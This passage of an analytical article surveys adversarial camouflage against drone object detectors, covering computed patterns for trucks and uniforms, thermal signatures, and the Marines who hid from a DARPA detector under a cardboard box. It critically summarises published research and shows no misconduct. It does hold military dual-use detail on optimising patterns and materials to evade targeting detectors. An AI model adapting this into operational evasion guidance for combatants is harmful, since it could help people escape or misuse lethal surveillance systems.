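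Yeghiazaryan and colleagues took six to nine hours to compute a new pattern on a single graphics processor, and an army needs to do that only once for each design. If repainting a truck took nine hours, repainting 1,000 would take 9,000 hours of work.

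## Patterns meant to escape both people and machines

Painting a computed pattern on a truck to fool a detector may make people notice the truck sooner. The program selects colours that lower the detector's score, and these are often vivid, as in Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' overhead tests. *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, from IQT, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, questions whether patches on vehicles count as camouflage, because their presence is so easy to detect. *VFACamou* (2026), which presents a method for hiding soldiers from drones, treats the balance between fooling the detector and blending into the terrain as a central problem.

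Ordinary camouflage is designed to hide people from human observers, but in the physical tests in *AdvTiles* (2026), camouflage clothing had almost no effect on software that detects people.

Matching the background helps a person hide from both people and machines. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025), in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, pasted a man in various suits into photographs of a Dutch heath and an Amsterdam street. The average confidence of a small YOLO detector was 0.63 when the suit's colours came from the same scene and 0.77 when they came from the other scene. People also took longer to find the man when the colours matched, averaging 0.88 seconds instead of 0.67 on the heath. However, a detector that is 63 percent confident will still usually report a person. Hiding from machines starts to conflict with hiding from people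 when a designer wants a bigger effect on the detector than matching colours can provide.

### Limits on colour, structure and style

Designers keep a computed pattern inconspicuous by restricting what the program can change. The simplest restriction is a fixed palette, such as the colours of the nets that NATO forces use. Restricting colour weakens the pattern's effect on the detector, as Suryanto and colleagues found when they shifted their car pattern towards background colours.

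A designer can also require a pattern to have the structure of military camouflage. Kim, Yang and Oh (2023), of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development, did this in *Camouflaged Adversarial Patch Attack on Object Detector*. They optimised patches using measures that militaries use to assess camouflage, put them on images of army tanks and tested them against the YOLOv5 detector. They report that the patches looked more natural and that their effect on the detector remained competitive. But a patch that resembles camouflage can at best avoid drawing extra attention to the tank, because it does not make the rest of the tank harder to see.

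Another approach, described in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021), uses an image generator already trained to produce realistic pictures. A program searches the pictures the generator can produce for one that disrupts the detector, rather than changing pixels freely. The resulting patch looks like a picture of something, which may be less suspicious on a T-shirt than coloured noise but would look odd on a tank.

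### A splinter pattern in fixed colours

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, restricts both the colours and the structure of a pattern. The program scatters 256 points over a square, gives each a colour from a palette such as "Forest Spring" or "Urban", and gives every pixel the colour of the nearest point. This divides the square into straight-edged cells that resemble military splinter camouflage. The program can then improve the pattern only by moving the points, so it adjusts 512 coordinates, while an unrestricted pattern of the same 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values.

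If each pixel simply took the colour of the nearest point, the program would have no gradient to follow, because a small movement of a point would either switch a pixel to another colour or change nothing. Each pixel therefore gets a mixture of all the colours, in which point i has the weight

w_i = e^(−d_i/τ) / Σ_k e^(−d_k/τ)

Here d_i is the distance from the pixel to point i, and τ is 0.001. Suppose the pattern is one unit wide and the second-nearest point is 0.005 units farther away than the nearest, a difference of little more than a pixel's width. The nearest point then has e^5, or about 148, times the weight of the second-nearest. The colours therefore mix only along the borders between cells, so the pattern still looks like splinters.

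The researchers compared each optimised pattern with random patterns in the same palette, which isolated the effect of the computation. When they pasted the optimised pattern as a patch onto people in photographs, YOLOv10's average precision was 39 to 42 percent, only slightly below the 45 percent for random patterns. When they covered all the clothing of computer-generated people with it, average precision fell from 59–70 percent to 26–29 percent.

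The larger area was only part of the reason. In the same scenes, patterns optimised on clothing lowered the score by 35 to 51 points, compared with 6 to 8 for patterns optimised as pasted patches and then spread over clothing. The clothing-optimised patterns also lowered the scores of other versions of YOLO, by 37 points on average but only 18 for the most resistant one. All of these detectors were trained on the same public dataset, MS COCO.

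The effect depends on the exact colours. When the researchers kept the positions of the cells but changed the palette, the optimised patterns did no better than random ones, so an army could not compute one pattern and print it in green for forests and tan for deserts. In one forest pattern, lightening just the darkest green almost to lime raised the detector's score by about 17 points, which is a concern because cloth fades and collects dust.

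The paper concludes that a human observer cannot tell the optimised patterns from ordinary Voronoi patterns, but it includes no test with people and no printed cloth. If the conclusion is right, an enemy who sees the uniform will not realise that a computer designed it to fool a detector, but will still have seen the soldier. The researchers say they do not claim physical stealth.

### A natural-looking car and an inconspicuous one

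Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, tried to design a pattern that would escape both people and machines. Their method, UYE, first computes a base pattern whose colours differ as little as possible from those in 300 pictures of a simulated city. It then alters the pattern to draw a vision model's attention away from the car and towards the background, with penalties for departing from the base pattern and for losing "naturalness".

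To measure how natural a pattern looked during optimisation, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, rate 5,000 pictures from 0 to 10, then trained a smaller network to imitate the ratings. When GPT-4o was given carefully written instructions, its average ratings of seven patterns correlated at 0.93 with those of 20 volunteers.

The researchers varied the strength of the two terms to measure the trade-off between them. The table gives average precision for YOLOv8 and predicted gaze from DeepGaze, a model that estimates where people look. A higher gaze figure means that the car attracts more attention.

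| Pattern on the car | Average precision | Naturalness, rated by GPT-4o | Predicted gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 5.2 | 0.24 |
| Base pattern in background colours | 45% | 5.6 | 0.27 |
| Attack without either limit | 12% | 3.8 | 0.40 |
| Attack with the naturalness term | 28% | 6.3 | 0.39 |
| Both terms, weak pull to the base pattern (UYE) | 22% | 5.9 | 0.36 |
| Both terms, strong pull to the base pattern | 44% | 5.6 | 0.28 |

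Making the pattern look natural nearly doubled YOLOv8's score, from 12 to 22 percent, but left it far below the 56 percent for the bare car. Pushing the pattern strongly towards the background colours cancelled almost all of the attack's effect. YOLOv8 scored about the same on UYE as on FCA, the earlier full-surface pattern for cars, but the volunteers rated UYE 6.0 for naturalness and FCA 3.7. The trade-off between looking natural and fooling the detector is therefore less rigid than the vivid early patterns suggested.

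However, the last two columns show that the naturalness term raised GPT-4o's rating from 3.8 to 6.3 but hardly changed the predicted gaze. Every pattern, including the one in background colours, attracted more predicted gaze than the bare car. The two measures probably differ because of what the raters had to judge. One sample answer in GPT-4o's instructions gives a bus with "normal purple paint" the full 10 points, so "natural" here means that nobody would suspect a trick. That may be enough for a car in a city, but a purple army truck would be easy to see in a field even if its paint looked normal.

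The ratings also depend on which other patterns the volunteers see. In a first round, they gave the pattern by Hu and colleagues 5.4 and FCA 3.1. In a second round, with the same set-up but a different selection of patterns, they gave the two 3.5 and 3.7, reversing the order. A difference of about a point between two methods therefore means little.

The patterns performed less well in the physical test. Xie and colleagues printed them on paper, stuck them to a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt with a phone. YOLOv8's score was 0.74 for the bare truck and 0.84 with the UYE pattern, so the pattern made the truck easier to detect. The score of a second detector, GroundingDINO, fell only from 0.92 to 0.80. Xie and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as effective in the real world, citing maps of the models' attention.

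### Camouflage drawn into photographs

In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) camouflaged vehicles without using a 3D model of them. The team, which includes two researchers from the US Army Research Laboratory, trained an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs while keeping their shape. The generator copies the style either from the ground immediately around the vehicle or from something typical of the scene, such as a tree in a parking lot. In a second round of training, the researchers added an attack term that pushes the detector to classify the vehicle as background.

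They tested the method on aerial photographs from New Zealand and everyday photographs from MS COCO. The table gives average precision, in percent, on the aerial photographs. They designed the camouflage against two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet.

| Change to the vehicle | Faster R-CNN | ViTDet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 98 |
| Style of the surroundings, no attack term | 92 | 85 |
| Style of the surroundings, with attack term | 18 | 14 |
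| Style of a typical object, no attack term | 77 | 53 |
| Style of a typical object, with attack term | 28 | 11 |

Blending a car into its surroundings lowered Faster R-CNN's score by only 6 points, and the details that the program added for the attack term lowered it by another 74. So two cars that both imitate the ground they stand on can have very different chances of detection.

Those details may be too fine to paint or photograph. The aerial pictures measure 112 by 112 pixels, with each pixel covering 12.5 centimetres of ground, and the researchers enlarged them to 512 by 512 before editing. The generator could therefore add details less than three centimetres wide, which the original camera could not have recorded.

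The method also produces a new picture of the vehicle for each photograph, not one paint scheme that a crew could apply. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not model 3D geometry, materials or changes of viewpoint. This matters because patterns made for a single picture are much stronger than patterns that must work in many, as Shrestha and colleagues found with their decals. Fang and colleagues did cut out camouflaged vehicles and place them against other backgrounds of the same type, some with fog or rain, but they still showed each vehicle from the same side. Average precision in this test was 38 percent, compared with 99.5 percent for unaltered vehicles.

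For a physical test, they projected the edited images onto 3D-printed models in a nearly dark room and photographed them from beside the projector. They report that the detector missed the vehicle in all 15 cases, but the confidence thresholds were very high, at 0.948 for the aerial scenes and 0.806 for the others. They report only that the scores stayed below 0.55 in the aerial scenes and below 0.71 in the others, so a detector with an ordinary threshold of 0.50 might have found some of the vehicles.

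### What tests with people measure

The most direct test of camouflage is to have people look for the target. Van der Burg and colleagues showed 64 of their composite pictures to six people with no military background, two of whom were researchers on the study. They timed how long each person took to find the man. They also measured how far from him a person could look and still recognise him out of the corner of the eye, an angle that good camouflage reduces.

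The purpose was to find out whether a detector could replace such tests. On the composite pictures, the detector's confidence correlated at −0.65 with search time and at 0.76 with the angle, so the detector was generally less confident when people found the man harder to spot. In 14 frames from a film of a real person in Dutch woodland camouflage, the correlation with the angle was 0.58, but the correlation with search time was not statistically significant. The person was easy to see in every frame, so search times varied little.

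The detector was misleading about one suit, which had a high-contrast blotchy pattern in the colours of the heath. It often missed this suit at close range, even in the street scene, where people found the heath-coloured suits slightly faster than the street-coloured ones. The researchers think that dark blotches made an arm or another body part seem to vanish, and that the detector needed to see most of the body while people could manage with less. A detector's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for human observers when a pattern affects the two differently, which is the case that matters here.

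In the human study by Fang and colleagues, participants saw a photograph with a box around the vehicle and chose which of three edited versions best matched the surroundings or a reference object. They preferred the new method in 53 percent of cases when it copied the surroundings and in 85 percent when it copied an object. This shows that the new method imitated a style better than two older methods did. The study did not test whether people would overlook the vehicle, because the box showed them where it was.

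Automatic similarity scores resemble the task of an observer in the field even less. Fang and colleagues use the structural similarity index, which compares the edited vehicle with the original and equals 1 when the two are identical. They report a score of about 0.97 on the aerial photographs. Using the index to check that the vehicle keeps its shape is reasonable, but a reader could mistake it for a measure of stealth, when a vehicle that still looks like itself may be easier for a person to recognise.

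Even a search test is easier than real surveillance. The six participants knew that every picture contained a person, and they usually needed less than two seconds, while an analyst may watch empty road for hours. But the analyst watches video, and movement makes even a well-matched object conspicuous, which is why Van der Burg and colleagues used only still pictures. A pattern that blends into the terrain therefore helps a parked truck more than a moving one.

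### How much of the video people watch

Whether a pattern needs to fool people depends on how many of them are looking. Suppose software finds a share m of the passing trucks, people watch a share w of the video, and a person who is watching notices a share p of the trucks that the software missed. The share found is then

m + (1 − m) × w × p

In a hypothetical example, software finds 20 percent of the trucks painted in a vivid pattern and 40 percent of those in a restrained one. A person notices 95 percent of the vivid trucks that the software missed, whether they are parked or moving. Among the restrained trucks it missed, the person notices 60 percent of those parked and 90 percent of those moving.

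| Share of the video that people watch | Vivid | Restrained, parked | Restrained, moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Half | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| All | 96% | 76% | 94% |

For parked trucks, the restrained pattern is better when people watch more than half of the video. For moving trucks, it is better only when they watch more than about 90 percent, because movement reveals the truck anyway.

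If people look only at the software's alerts, they never see a truck that the software misses, and the top row applies. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* notes that detectors are often the first stage of a chain that informs human operators. A restrained pattern could still help at the next stage if an operator glances at an alert, sees nothing clearly and dismisses it. But with these numbers, operators would have to dismiss half of the correct alerts before the restrained pattern did as well as the vivid one. If the drone attacks without human confirmation, the restrained pattern loses this possible advantage.

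A truck crew seldom knows whether software or a person is watching for it. The same road may have a drone that searches by software, another with a pilot watching the screen, and a resident with a telephone. A crew that paints its truck in a vivid pattern is betting that the drone searching by software is the most dangerous of these. The Russian crews who painted stripes on their trucks made the same bet, though they did not use a computer to design the stripes.

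Analysts who search recorded video for vehicles that the software missed will probably find the vividly patterned ones first, and developers can then retrain the software on those images. A subdued pattern might stay effective for longer because fewer images of the vehicles it hid would end up in the training data, but none of these studies tested that.

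## Soldiers' uniforms, patterned clothing and disguise

A computed pattern is harder to put on a soldier than on a truck. The side of a truck keeps its shape, but a jacket folds and stretches as the soldier walks. An arm or a rifle often covers part of the chest, and body armour, pouches and a pack hide much of the rest.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) compared people with stop signs, which earlier researchers had used to test such patterns. A stop sign always has the same shape and is usually red and beside a street. People differ in size, clothing and posture, appear in all kinds of places, and look different from the front and the back. There is also no spot on a person where a pattern will always be visible.

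Soldiers also take up few pixels. With the camera assumed earlier for trucks (a picture 1,280 pixels wide and an 84-degree lens), a standing soldier seen from the side is about 13 pixels tall and 4 wide at 100 metres, and 3 tall and 1 wide at 400 metres. From a drone 100 metres directly overhead, little more than a helmet, shoulders and perhaps a pack is visible, in an area of about 4 by 2 pixels. The camera can't resolve a clothing pattern at that size, though the detector may well miss the soldier whatever they are wearing.

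It is also difficult to hide a person with patterned clothing because a detector usually considers hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes that overlap the person, and reports the one with the highest score (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019, *Making an Invisibility Cloak*). If the pattern suppresses only that box, the detector reports the next best one. The pattern therefore has to suppress all of them at once, even though it leaves the face, hands and often the legs uncovered.

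### From a printed board to a T-shirt

Thys and colleagues avoided the problem of cloth by printing their patch on a board about 40 centimetres square, which a person held in front of the body. They optimised the patch against YOLOv2, a public detector. When they pasted it into photographs of pedestrians, the detector found 26 percent of the people it had found without the patch. With a patch of random noise it found 87 percent, so most of the drop came from the computed pattern rather than from covering the chest.

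That patch lowered the detector's confidence that a box contained any object. A patch that lowered only the score for "person" was much weaker, and the detector still found 78 percent of the people. The printed board also seemed to work on video, but the researchers did not measure how often. The person carrying it had to hold it in the right position, and the patch did not work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

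Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, then put a pattern on cloth. To learn how a shirt deforms, they printed a checkerboard on one, filmed people walking in it and recorded how the corners of the squares moved from frame to frame. They used these movements to fit a formula, called a thin plate spline, for how far any other point on the shirt moves:

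Δ(x, y) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σ cᵢ U(rᵢ), where U(r) = r² log r

Here rᵢ is the distance from the point to checkerboard corner i. The first three terms shift, stretch and slant the whole pattern, and the sum adds the bending. The program then optimised the pattern over many such deformations and over changes in size, angle and brightness. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer.

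| Pattern | Added digitally | Printed on a shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues' method | 24 | 18 |
| Xu and colleagues' method without the cloth formula | 48 | 37 |
| Xu and colleagues' method with the cloth formula | 74 | 57 |

Modelling the cloth raised the success rate of the printed shirt by 20 percentage points. But the shirt worked well only within about four metres of the camera and 20 degrees of straight ahead, and beyond seven metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers seven metres in a quarter of a second. The shirt also worked in 63 percent of frames when the wearer ran in place but in only 32 percent when the wearer sat, because sitting hid more of it. A pattern designed against one detector and tested digitally on the other succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of frames.

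Wu and colleagues also modelled cloth but got the opposite result. The pattern they trained with random crumpling, simulated using the same kind of formula, did worse than the pattern trained without it. They think the extra distortions made the optimisation too difficult. The two results may be compatible, because Xu and colleagues measured how a real shirt moves, while random crumpling probably includes many shapes that a shirt never takes.

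Their best sweatshirts hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs but did not work well against other detectors. The pattern also performed poorly when they tested it on an upside-down poster, which suggests that it exploited specific weaknesses in the detector and that an arbitrary busy print would not have worked as well. This sensitivity to orientation matters for soldiers, who spend much of their time lying down. Thys and colleagues optimised their patch for rotations of up to 20 degrees each way, but a soldier who drops to the ground can turn the pattern by 90 degrees.

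To find out why printed patterns are weaker than digital ones, Wu and colleagues made paper dolls, which were printed photographs of people with small paper patches laid on top. These patches worked only slightly better than the full-size posters, even though the test involved no cloth or moving person. They concluded that most of the loss came from the camera, through pixelation, compression and automatic processing of the picture. A drone that sends compressed video over a weak radio link would probably weaken the patterns further.

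Movement still makes patterned clothing less effective. The clothes in *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) evaded YOLOv2 up to 100 percent of the time when the wearer stood still and 77 percent when the wearer moved.

### Tiles that survive a fold or a strap

*AdvTiles*, from August 2026, is closer to a uniform, with a pattern that covers a shirt and trousers and looks like ordinary camouflage. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Their program designs 76 square tiles and chooses one for each cell of a grid, with penalties for mismatched edges. Each tile carries its own part of the attack, so the others should still work when a fold or strap covers some of them.

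In the physical tests, the detector missed the wearer more than 90 percent of the time from most directions. The digital tests measured how this changes with distance. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the detector missed the person.

| Distance | 3 m | 4.5 m | 6 m | 7.5 m | 9 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 96 | 94 | 93 | 72 | 61 |
| Random camouflage pattern | 17 | 24 | 30 | 30 | 32 |

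The computed pattern still seems to hide the wearer most of the time at nine metres. But its advantage over random camouflage fell from 79 percentage points at three metres to 29 at nine, because the detector also missed more people in random camouflage when they appeared smaller. The pattern's success rate also fell from 99 percent with the camera 5 degrees above the horizontal to 89 percent at 30 degrees, the steepest angle tested.

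### VFACamou and the view from a drone

*VFACamou*, published in June 2026, describes clothing designed to hide people from drones. An image generator produces a pattern from a text prompt such as "trunk", and the program wraps it around a 3D model of a person in many poses. It then renders the same pattern from random directions all around the body, with the camera 2 to 18 degrees above the horizontal and the person at four different sizes. A separate model estimates the light in each background photograph so that the program can light the person to match.

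The program tries to minimise this total:

L = L_detection + λ × (L_colour + L_pattern)

The detection term is the largest overlap between the box around the real person and any box that the detector labels "person" with enough confidence. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If three boxes have overlaps of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the term is 0.8, and the program works on the box with the largest overlap until it moves away from the person, loses its label or drops below the confidence threshold.

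The colour term measures how far the pattern's colours are from a set of military ones, such as jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey, with weights that depend on the terrain. The pattern term keeps the contrast within small areas close to a target value, since military camouflage usually has moderate local contrast. Together, the two terms raised the measured colour similarity to the surroundings from 64 to 75 percent. The paper describes the clothing as deceiving human observers too, but reports no test in which people looked for the wearer.

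The team designed one pattern against Faster R-CNN and another against YOLOv8, then tested each digitally on eight detectors. The table shows how often the detectors missed the person, in percent. UV-Attack is an earlier method for clothing.

| Detector | VFACamou, designed against Faster R-CNN | VFACamou, designed against YOLOv8 | UV-Attack, designed against YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93 | 54 | 52 |
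| Mask R-CNN | 96 | 79 | 72 |
| RetinaNet | 90 | 58 | 62 |
| FCOS | 96 | 68 | 70 |
| SSD | 78 | 57 | 61 |
| YOLOv3 | 40 | 25 | 36 |
| YOLOv8 | 66 | 67 | 58 |
| YOLOv9 | 56 | 14 | 22 |

The pattern designed against Faster R-CNN also worked well against other detectors, especially Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN. It was less effective against the YOLO family, which is fast enough for live video and therefore a more likely choice for a drone. YOLOv9 still found the person in 44 percent of pictures, which would be 11 detections a second at 25 frames a second.

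The team's method beat all earlier ones when the patterns were designed against Faster R-CNN. When they were designed against YOLOv8, UV-Attack beat it on five of the eight detectors, although the team reports that its method consistently beat all earlier ones.

These figures come from a strict test, in which a box counted as a detection if its overlap with the person was at least 0.1. Many researchers require 0.5, which can make a pattern look much more effective than it is. Against Faster R-CNN, an older pattern called AdvTexture succeeded 62 percent of the time when the required overlap was 0.5, but only 8 percent when it was 0.01. In about half of the pictures, the detector drew a badly fitting box that still touched the person, and a drone could fly towards that box just as well as towards an accurate one. VFACamou's pattern succeeded in 93 percent of pictures at both thresholds.

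For the physical test, the team printed the pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed one wearer outdoors with a drone, varying the posture, distance and angle. They ran the video through five detectors and counted the frames in which each missed the person. The paper presents the results in a chart, without numbers in the text, and calls them strong. It does not give the drone's height or describe a comparison with the same person in ordinary clothes, so it is hard to tell from the test how high a drone could fly before the pattern stopped working, or how much of the effect came from the pattern.

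The range of views in training is a more basic limit. A drone flying at 32 metres is 18 degrees above the horizontal when it is 100 metres away along the ground. A Hornet flying at 200 metres looks down at a target at about 24 degrees from 500 metres away and 42 degrees from 300 metres away. A small drone that drops grenades may hover directly overhead. Training on several sizes raised the success rate against Faster R-CNN from 59 to 93 percent, but those sizes varied by a factor of only 1.5, while a person appears ten times larger as a drone closes from 300 metres to 30.

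### A shirt designed against one known detector

The artist Simon Weckert has made a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes to protest against police cameras. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, Koebler (2026) describes standing in front of a camera running YOLO while a screen showed a green box with the word "person". The box disappeared when Koebler held up the shirt and came back when Koebler took the shirt away.

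Weckert installed YOLO and changed the shirt's pattern step by step until the detector's confidence dropped. The demonstration shows that the shirt works against that detector when somebody holds it up to the camera at close range. Some of the effect could come from covering the body. In Wu and colleagues' digital tests, a plain grey patch lowered YOLOv2's average precision for people from 64 to 48 percent, and a computed patch lowered it to 11 percent.

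Berlin's police have not said which software runs on their new cameras at the Kottbusser Tor subway station, so Weckert does not claim that the shirt works there. An army likewise does not know which software an enemy's drones run. Weckert plans to release a new pattern with every new version of YOLO, which is realistic for an artist selling shirts but would be difficult for an army with hundreds of thousands of soldiers to clothe.

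### Marines in a cardboard box

A group of US Marines evaded a military detection system without computing anything. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes this in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, based on an account by Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The system was meant to warn a squad that people were approaching. It was an early product of the Squad X Core Technologies programme, which DARPA (2016) said would develop new tools for infantry squads.

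According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot's AI camera to provide training data. On the seventh day, engineers put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to approach and touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling audibly the whole way. Another walked up behind branches stripped from a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

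Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) quotes Scharre's explanation that the AI "had been trained to detect humans walking", not humans somersaulting or disguised as trees. Scharre calls this distributional shift. The Marines' movements and disguises differed from the examples in the AI's training data, as a pink tank would differ from the usual images of tanks.

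Unlike the designer of an adversarial pattern, the Marines had no model to optimise against and no score to measure their progress. They only had to guess what the training pictures lacked, which was easier because they had posed for those pictures themselves. Their tricks also did not depend on exact pixel colours, so distance, compression and dirt would have mattered much less than they do for a printed pattern.

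The three tricks probably worked for somewhat different reasons. A somersaulting Marine is fully visible, so the detector must have failed mostly because the posture and movement were unfamiliar. The box and the branches also hid most of the body. A detector trained on somersaults might still have missed a Marine inside a box, unless it had also learned that boxes do not normally move by themselves.

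The result is striking, but it rests on only eight successes. Even if each Marine had an independent 31 percent chance of being detected, all eight would go undetected about 5 percent of the time. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the system was an early prototype and that it exceeded expectations in the next experiment, which took place in a far more challenging environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not show what AI could do by 2023. Developers can add footage of people crawling and rolling to the training data within days, and armies that train their systems on combat video already have plenty of footage of soldiers in odd positions.

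Scharre notes that a person would easily have seen through the tricks. Against a drone with a pilot, a walking fir tree is probably worse than no disguise at all. (Dressing as a civilian or an enemy soldier might work on both the pilot and the software, but the law of war restricts it.)

### What Ukraine has changed in its uniforms

Ukraine has approved a new camouflage pattern, MM-25, in addition to the pixelated MM-14 that its army adopted in 2014. UNITED24 Media's *How Drone Warfare Is Forcing Ukraine to Rethink Military Uniforms* describes MM-25 as similar to Western patterns meant to work acceptably in many kinds of terrain. The Defence Ministry is introducing it in limited trial batches because front-line units asked for it and had already bought similar uniforms with their own money.

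Soldiers preferred MultiCam, the best-known Western pattern of this type, largely because the cloth was lighter, more breathable and more durable. Drones do not seem to be the main reason for the change. A Ukrainian sergeant named Nick told UNITED24 Media, "The actual camouflage pattern doesn't really matter that much." Nick said that any neutral earth tone gets dirty and blends in after a while, and that thermal drones detect soldiers anyway.

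Nick was more concerned about telling friend from foe, since both sides wear MultiCam and soldiers put coloured tape on their arms to avoid being shot by their own side. The tape could in principle help a detector distinguish the two sides, but only at close range. With the camera assumed above, one pixel covers 14 centimetres at 100 metres, which is wider than most tape.

The changes that Ukrainian units have made specifically because of drones concern heat more than colour, and include heat-blocking suits and cloaks for scouts, assault groups, snipers and evacuation teams. American snipers are moving in the same direction. An instructor quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army Sniper Course tests signature management tech to enhance health, safety* said that recent conflicts had involved a lot of drone activity and a need to hide from thermal systems. US Army researchers are also testing camouflage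 that could change with the landscape, inspired by Arctic foxes that turn white in winter (Seck, 2026, *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt*). This camouflage is meant to match the terrain better, which does not require knowledge of the enemy's software.

### Hiding from a pilot and hiding from software

Most of what soldiers do to hide from drones is meant to keep the people watching the video from noticing them. *How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones*, a Ukrainian infantry guide, tells soldiers to move and stop in the shade of trees and to keep apart. It tells them not to run, because sudden movements are very noticeable, and to freeze and keep low if a drone appears high up and far away. The guide also warns against litter, new footpaths and freshly covered windows, because the enemy will compare recordings and notice what has changed.

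Some ways of hiding from people also work against a detector. Shade lowers the contrast between a soldier and the ground for any daylight camera, and a roof of branches hides the body from both people and detectors. Van der Burg and colleagues found that clothes in the colours of the scene lowered a detector's confidence and also slowed people's search.

Keeping still helps soldiers hide from people because movement attracts the eye, but a detector that examines each frame separately does not use movement. It gives a motionless soldier standing in the open about the same score as a walking one. Lying flat may help because it changes the soldier's outline, though it helps less if the training data includes many soldiers lying flat. Picking up litter does not affect a detector that looks only for people, but it would affect software that compares pictures of the same position from different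 days.

A pattern computed to fool AI hides a soldier from a drone pilot no better than ordinary camouflage in the same colours. Pilots still choose the targets of most attack drones, so soldiers have good reason to prioritise staying in shade and keeping still.

### Why no army has issued an adversarial uniform

No army is publicly known to have issued a uniform with an adversarial pattern. The Chinese Academy of Military Science was involved in AdvTiles, which shows military interest, but that work is research on a few garments.

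One obstacle is that uniforms change much more slowly than recognition software. MM-14 had been Ukraine's standard pattern for more than a decade when the Defence Ministry approved MM-25, and even then the new uniform began with trial batches. The ministry adds training data for its recognition software every day. Soldiers would probably still be wearing a pattern computed against this year's detector many software versions later. The enemy could also photograph the pattern, or take uniforms from prisoners, and train its detectors to look for it, as Ukraine could with the striped trucks.

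Ordinary camouflage is already hard to get right. The US Army introduced its Universal Camouflage Pattern in 2004, and it performed so poorly in Iraq and Afghanistan that soldiers' complaints reached Congress. Investigators later found that it had not done well in the initial tests either. A European researcher told UNITED24 Media that developers now test camouflage with visual and thermal sensors at different distances and against jungle, desert and urban backgrounds. An army testing an adversarial uniform would also need a good substitute for the enemy's detector, and would have to repeat the tests whenever that detector changed.

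The pattern also has to survive wear. In Nick's experience, dirt improves an ordinary uniform, but it could ruin a computed pattern that depends on exact colours, as the optimised splinter patterns did. Armour and packs would need the pattern too, because they cover the part of the body where it is most effective.

Clothing that also has to fool thermal cameras is even harder to make. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design made of squares 2.5 centimetres wide, each either printed in colour or covered with aluminium film. A tailor sewed a shirt and trousers from the printed fabric and stuck film on every square marked with an X. If the two garments take three square metres of cloth, they have about 4,800 squares. The clothing evaded detectors that use both visible and thermal cameras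 99.6 percent of the time in simulation and 71 percent in physical tests. This outfit was made by hand, but a factory would have to put the film in the right places on every size of uniform, and the film would have to stay there through crawling, rain and washing.

Soldiers also have to be willing to wear a uniform with a computed pattern. Ukrainian soldiers spent their own money to replace an official uniform whose cloth they disliked. They would probably replace a computed-pattern uniform too if its fabric were stiff or sweaty, especially since they couldn't tell whether the pattern had ever kept a drone from recognizing them.

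## Thermal covers and radar reflectors

The colours of a uniform or the stripes on a truck change the light it reflects, but a thermal camera records the infrared radiation it gives off because it is warm. According to *Recent Advances in Graphene Adaptive Thermal Camouflage Devices*, most thermal cameras work at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres, which pass through air with little loss. A pattern designed for a daylight camera therefore does not work against a thermal one. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) notes that hot or cold materials cannot directly reproduce attacks based on visible texture.

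### What a thermal camera records

The power that each square metre of a surface radiates depends on its temperature and its material:

E = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is a constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and ε is the emissivity, the radiation the surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. *MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses emissivities of about 0.15 for polished aluminium and 0.90 for industrial ceramics.

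A face at 35°C with an emissivity close to 1 radiates about 510 watts per square metre, while ground at 10°C radiates about 360. The face therefore looks bright to a thermal camera at night, when a daylight camera might not detect it. A running engine and its exhaust are much hotter, and tyres warm up because they flex as they roll.

Ordinary paints have an emissivity of roughly 0.9 whatever their colour, so white stripes on a green truck barely change its thermal image. Dark paint absorbs more sunlight than white paint, however, so on a bright day the stripes may be several degrees cooler than the green paint and show up faintly, but the difference fades after dark.

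The camera also receives radiation that a surface reflects from its surroundings, as *Self-assembled skin-like metamaterials for dual-band camouflage* explains. For an opaque surface, the total is roughly

εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σT_s⁴

where T_s is the temperature of whatever the surface reflects. This matters for shiny covers, because a drone looking down at foil mostly sees a reflection of the sky. Suppose a foil blanket and the ground are both at 15°C, with emissivities of 0.15 and 0.95, under a clear night sky that radiates like a surface at −30°C. The ground then looks as if it were at about 13°C and the foil at about −22°C. Under low cloud at 5°C, the foil looks like 6°C and the ground like 14°C. (These figures are approximate, since a camera measures only part of the infrared range.)

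### Russian cloaks in Ukraine

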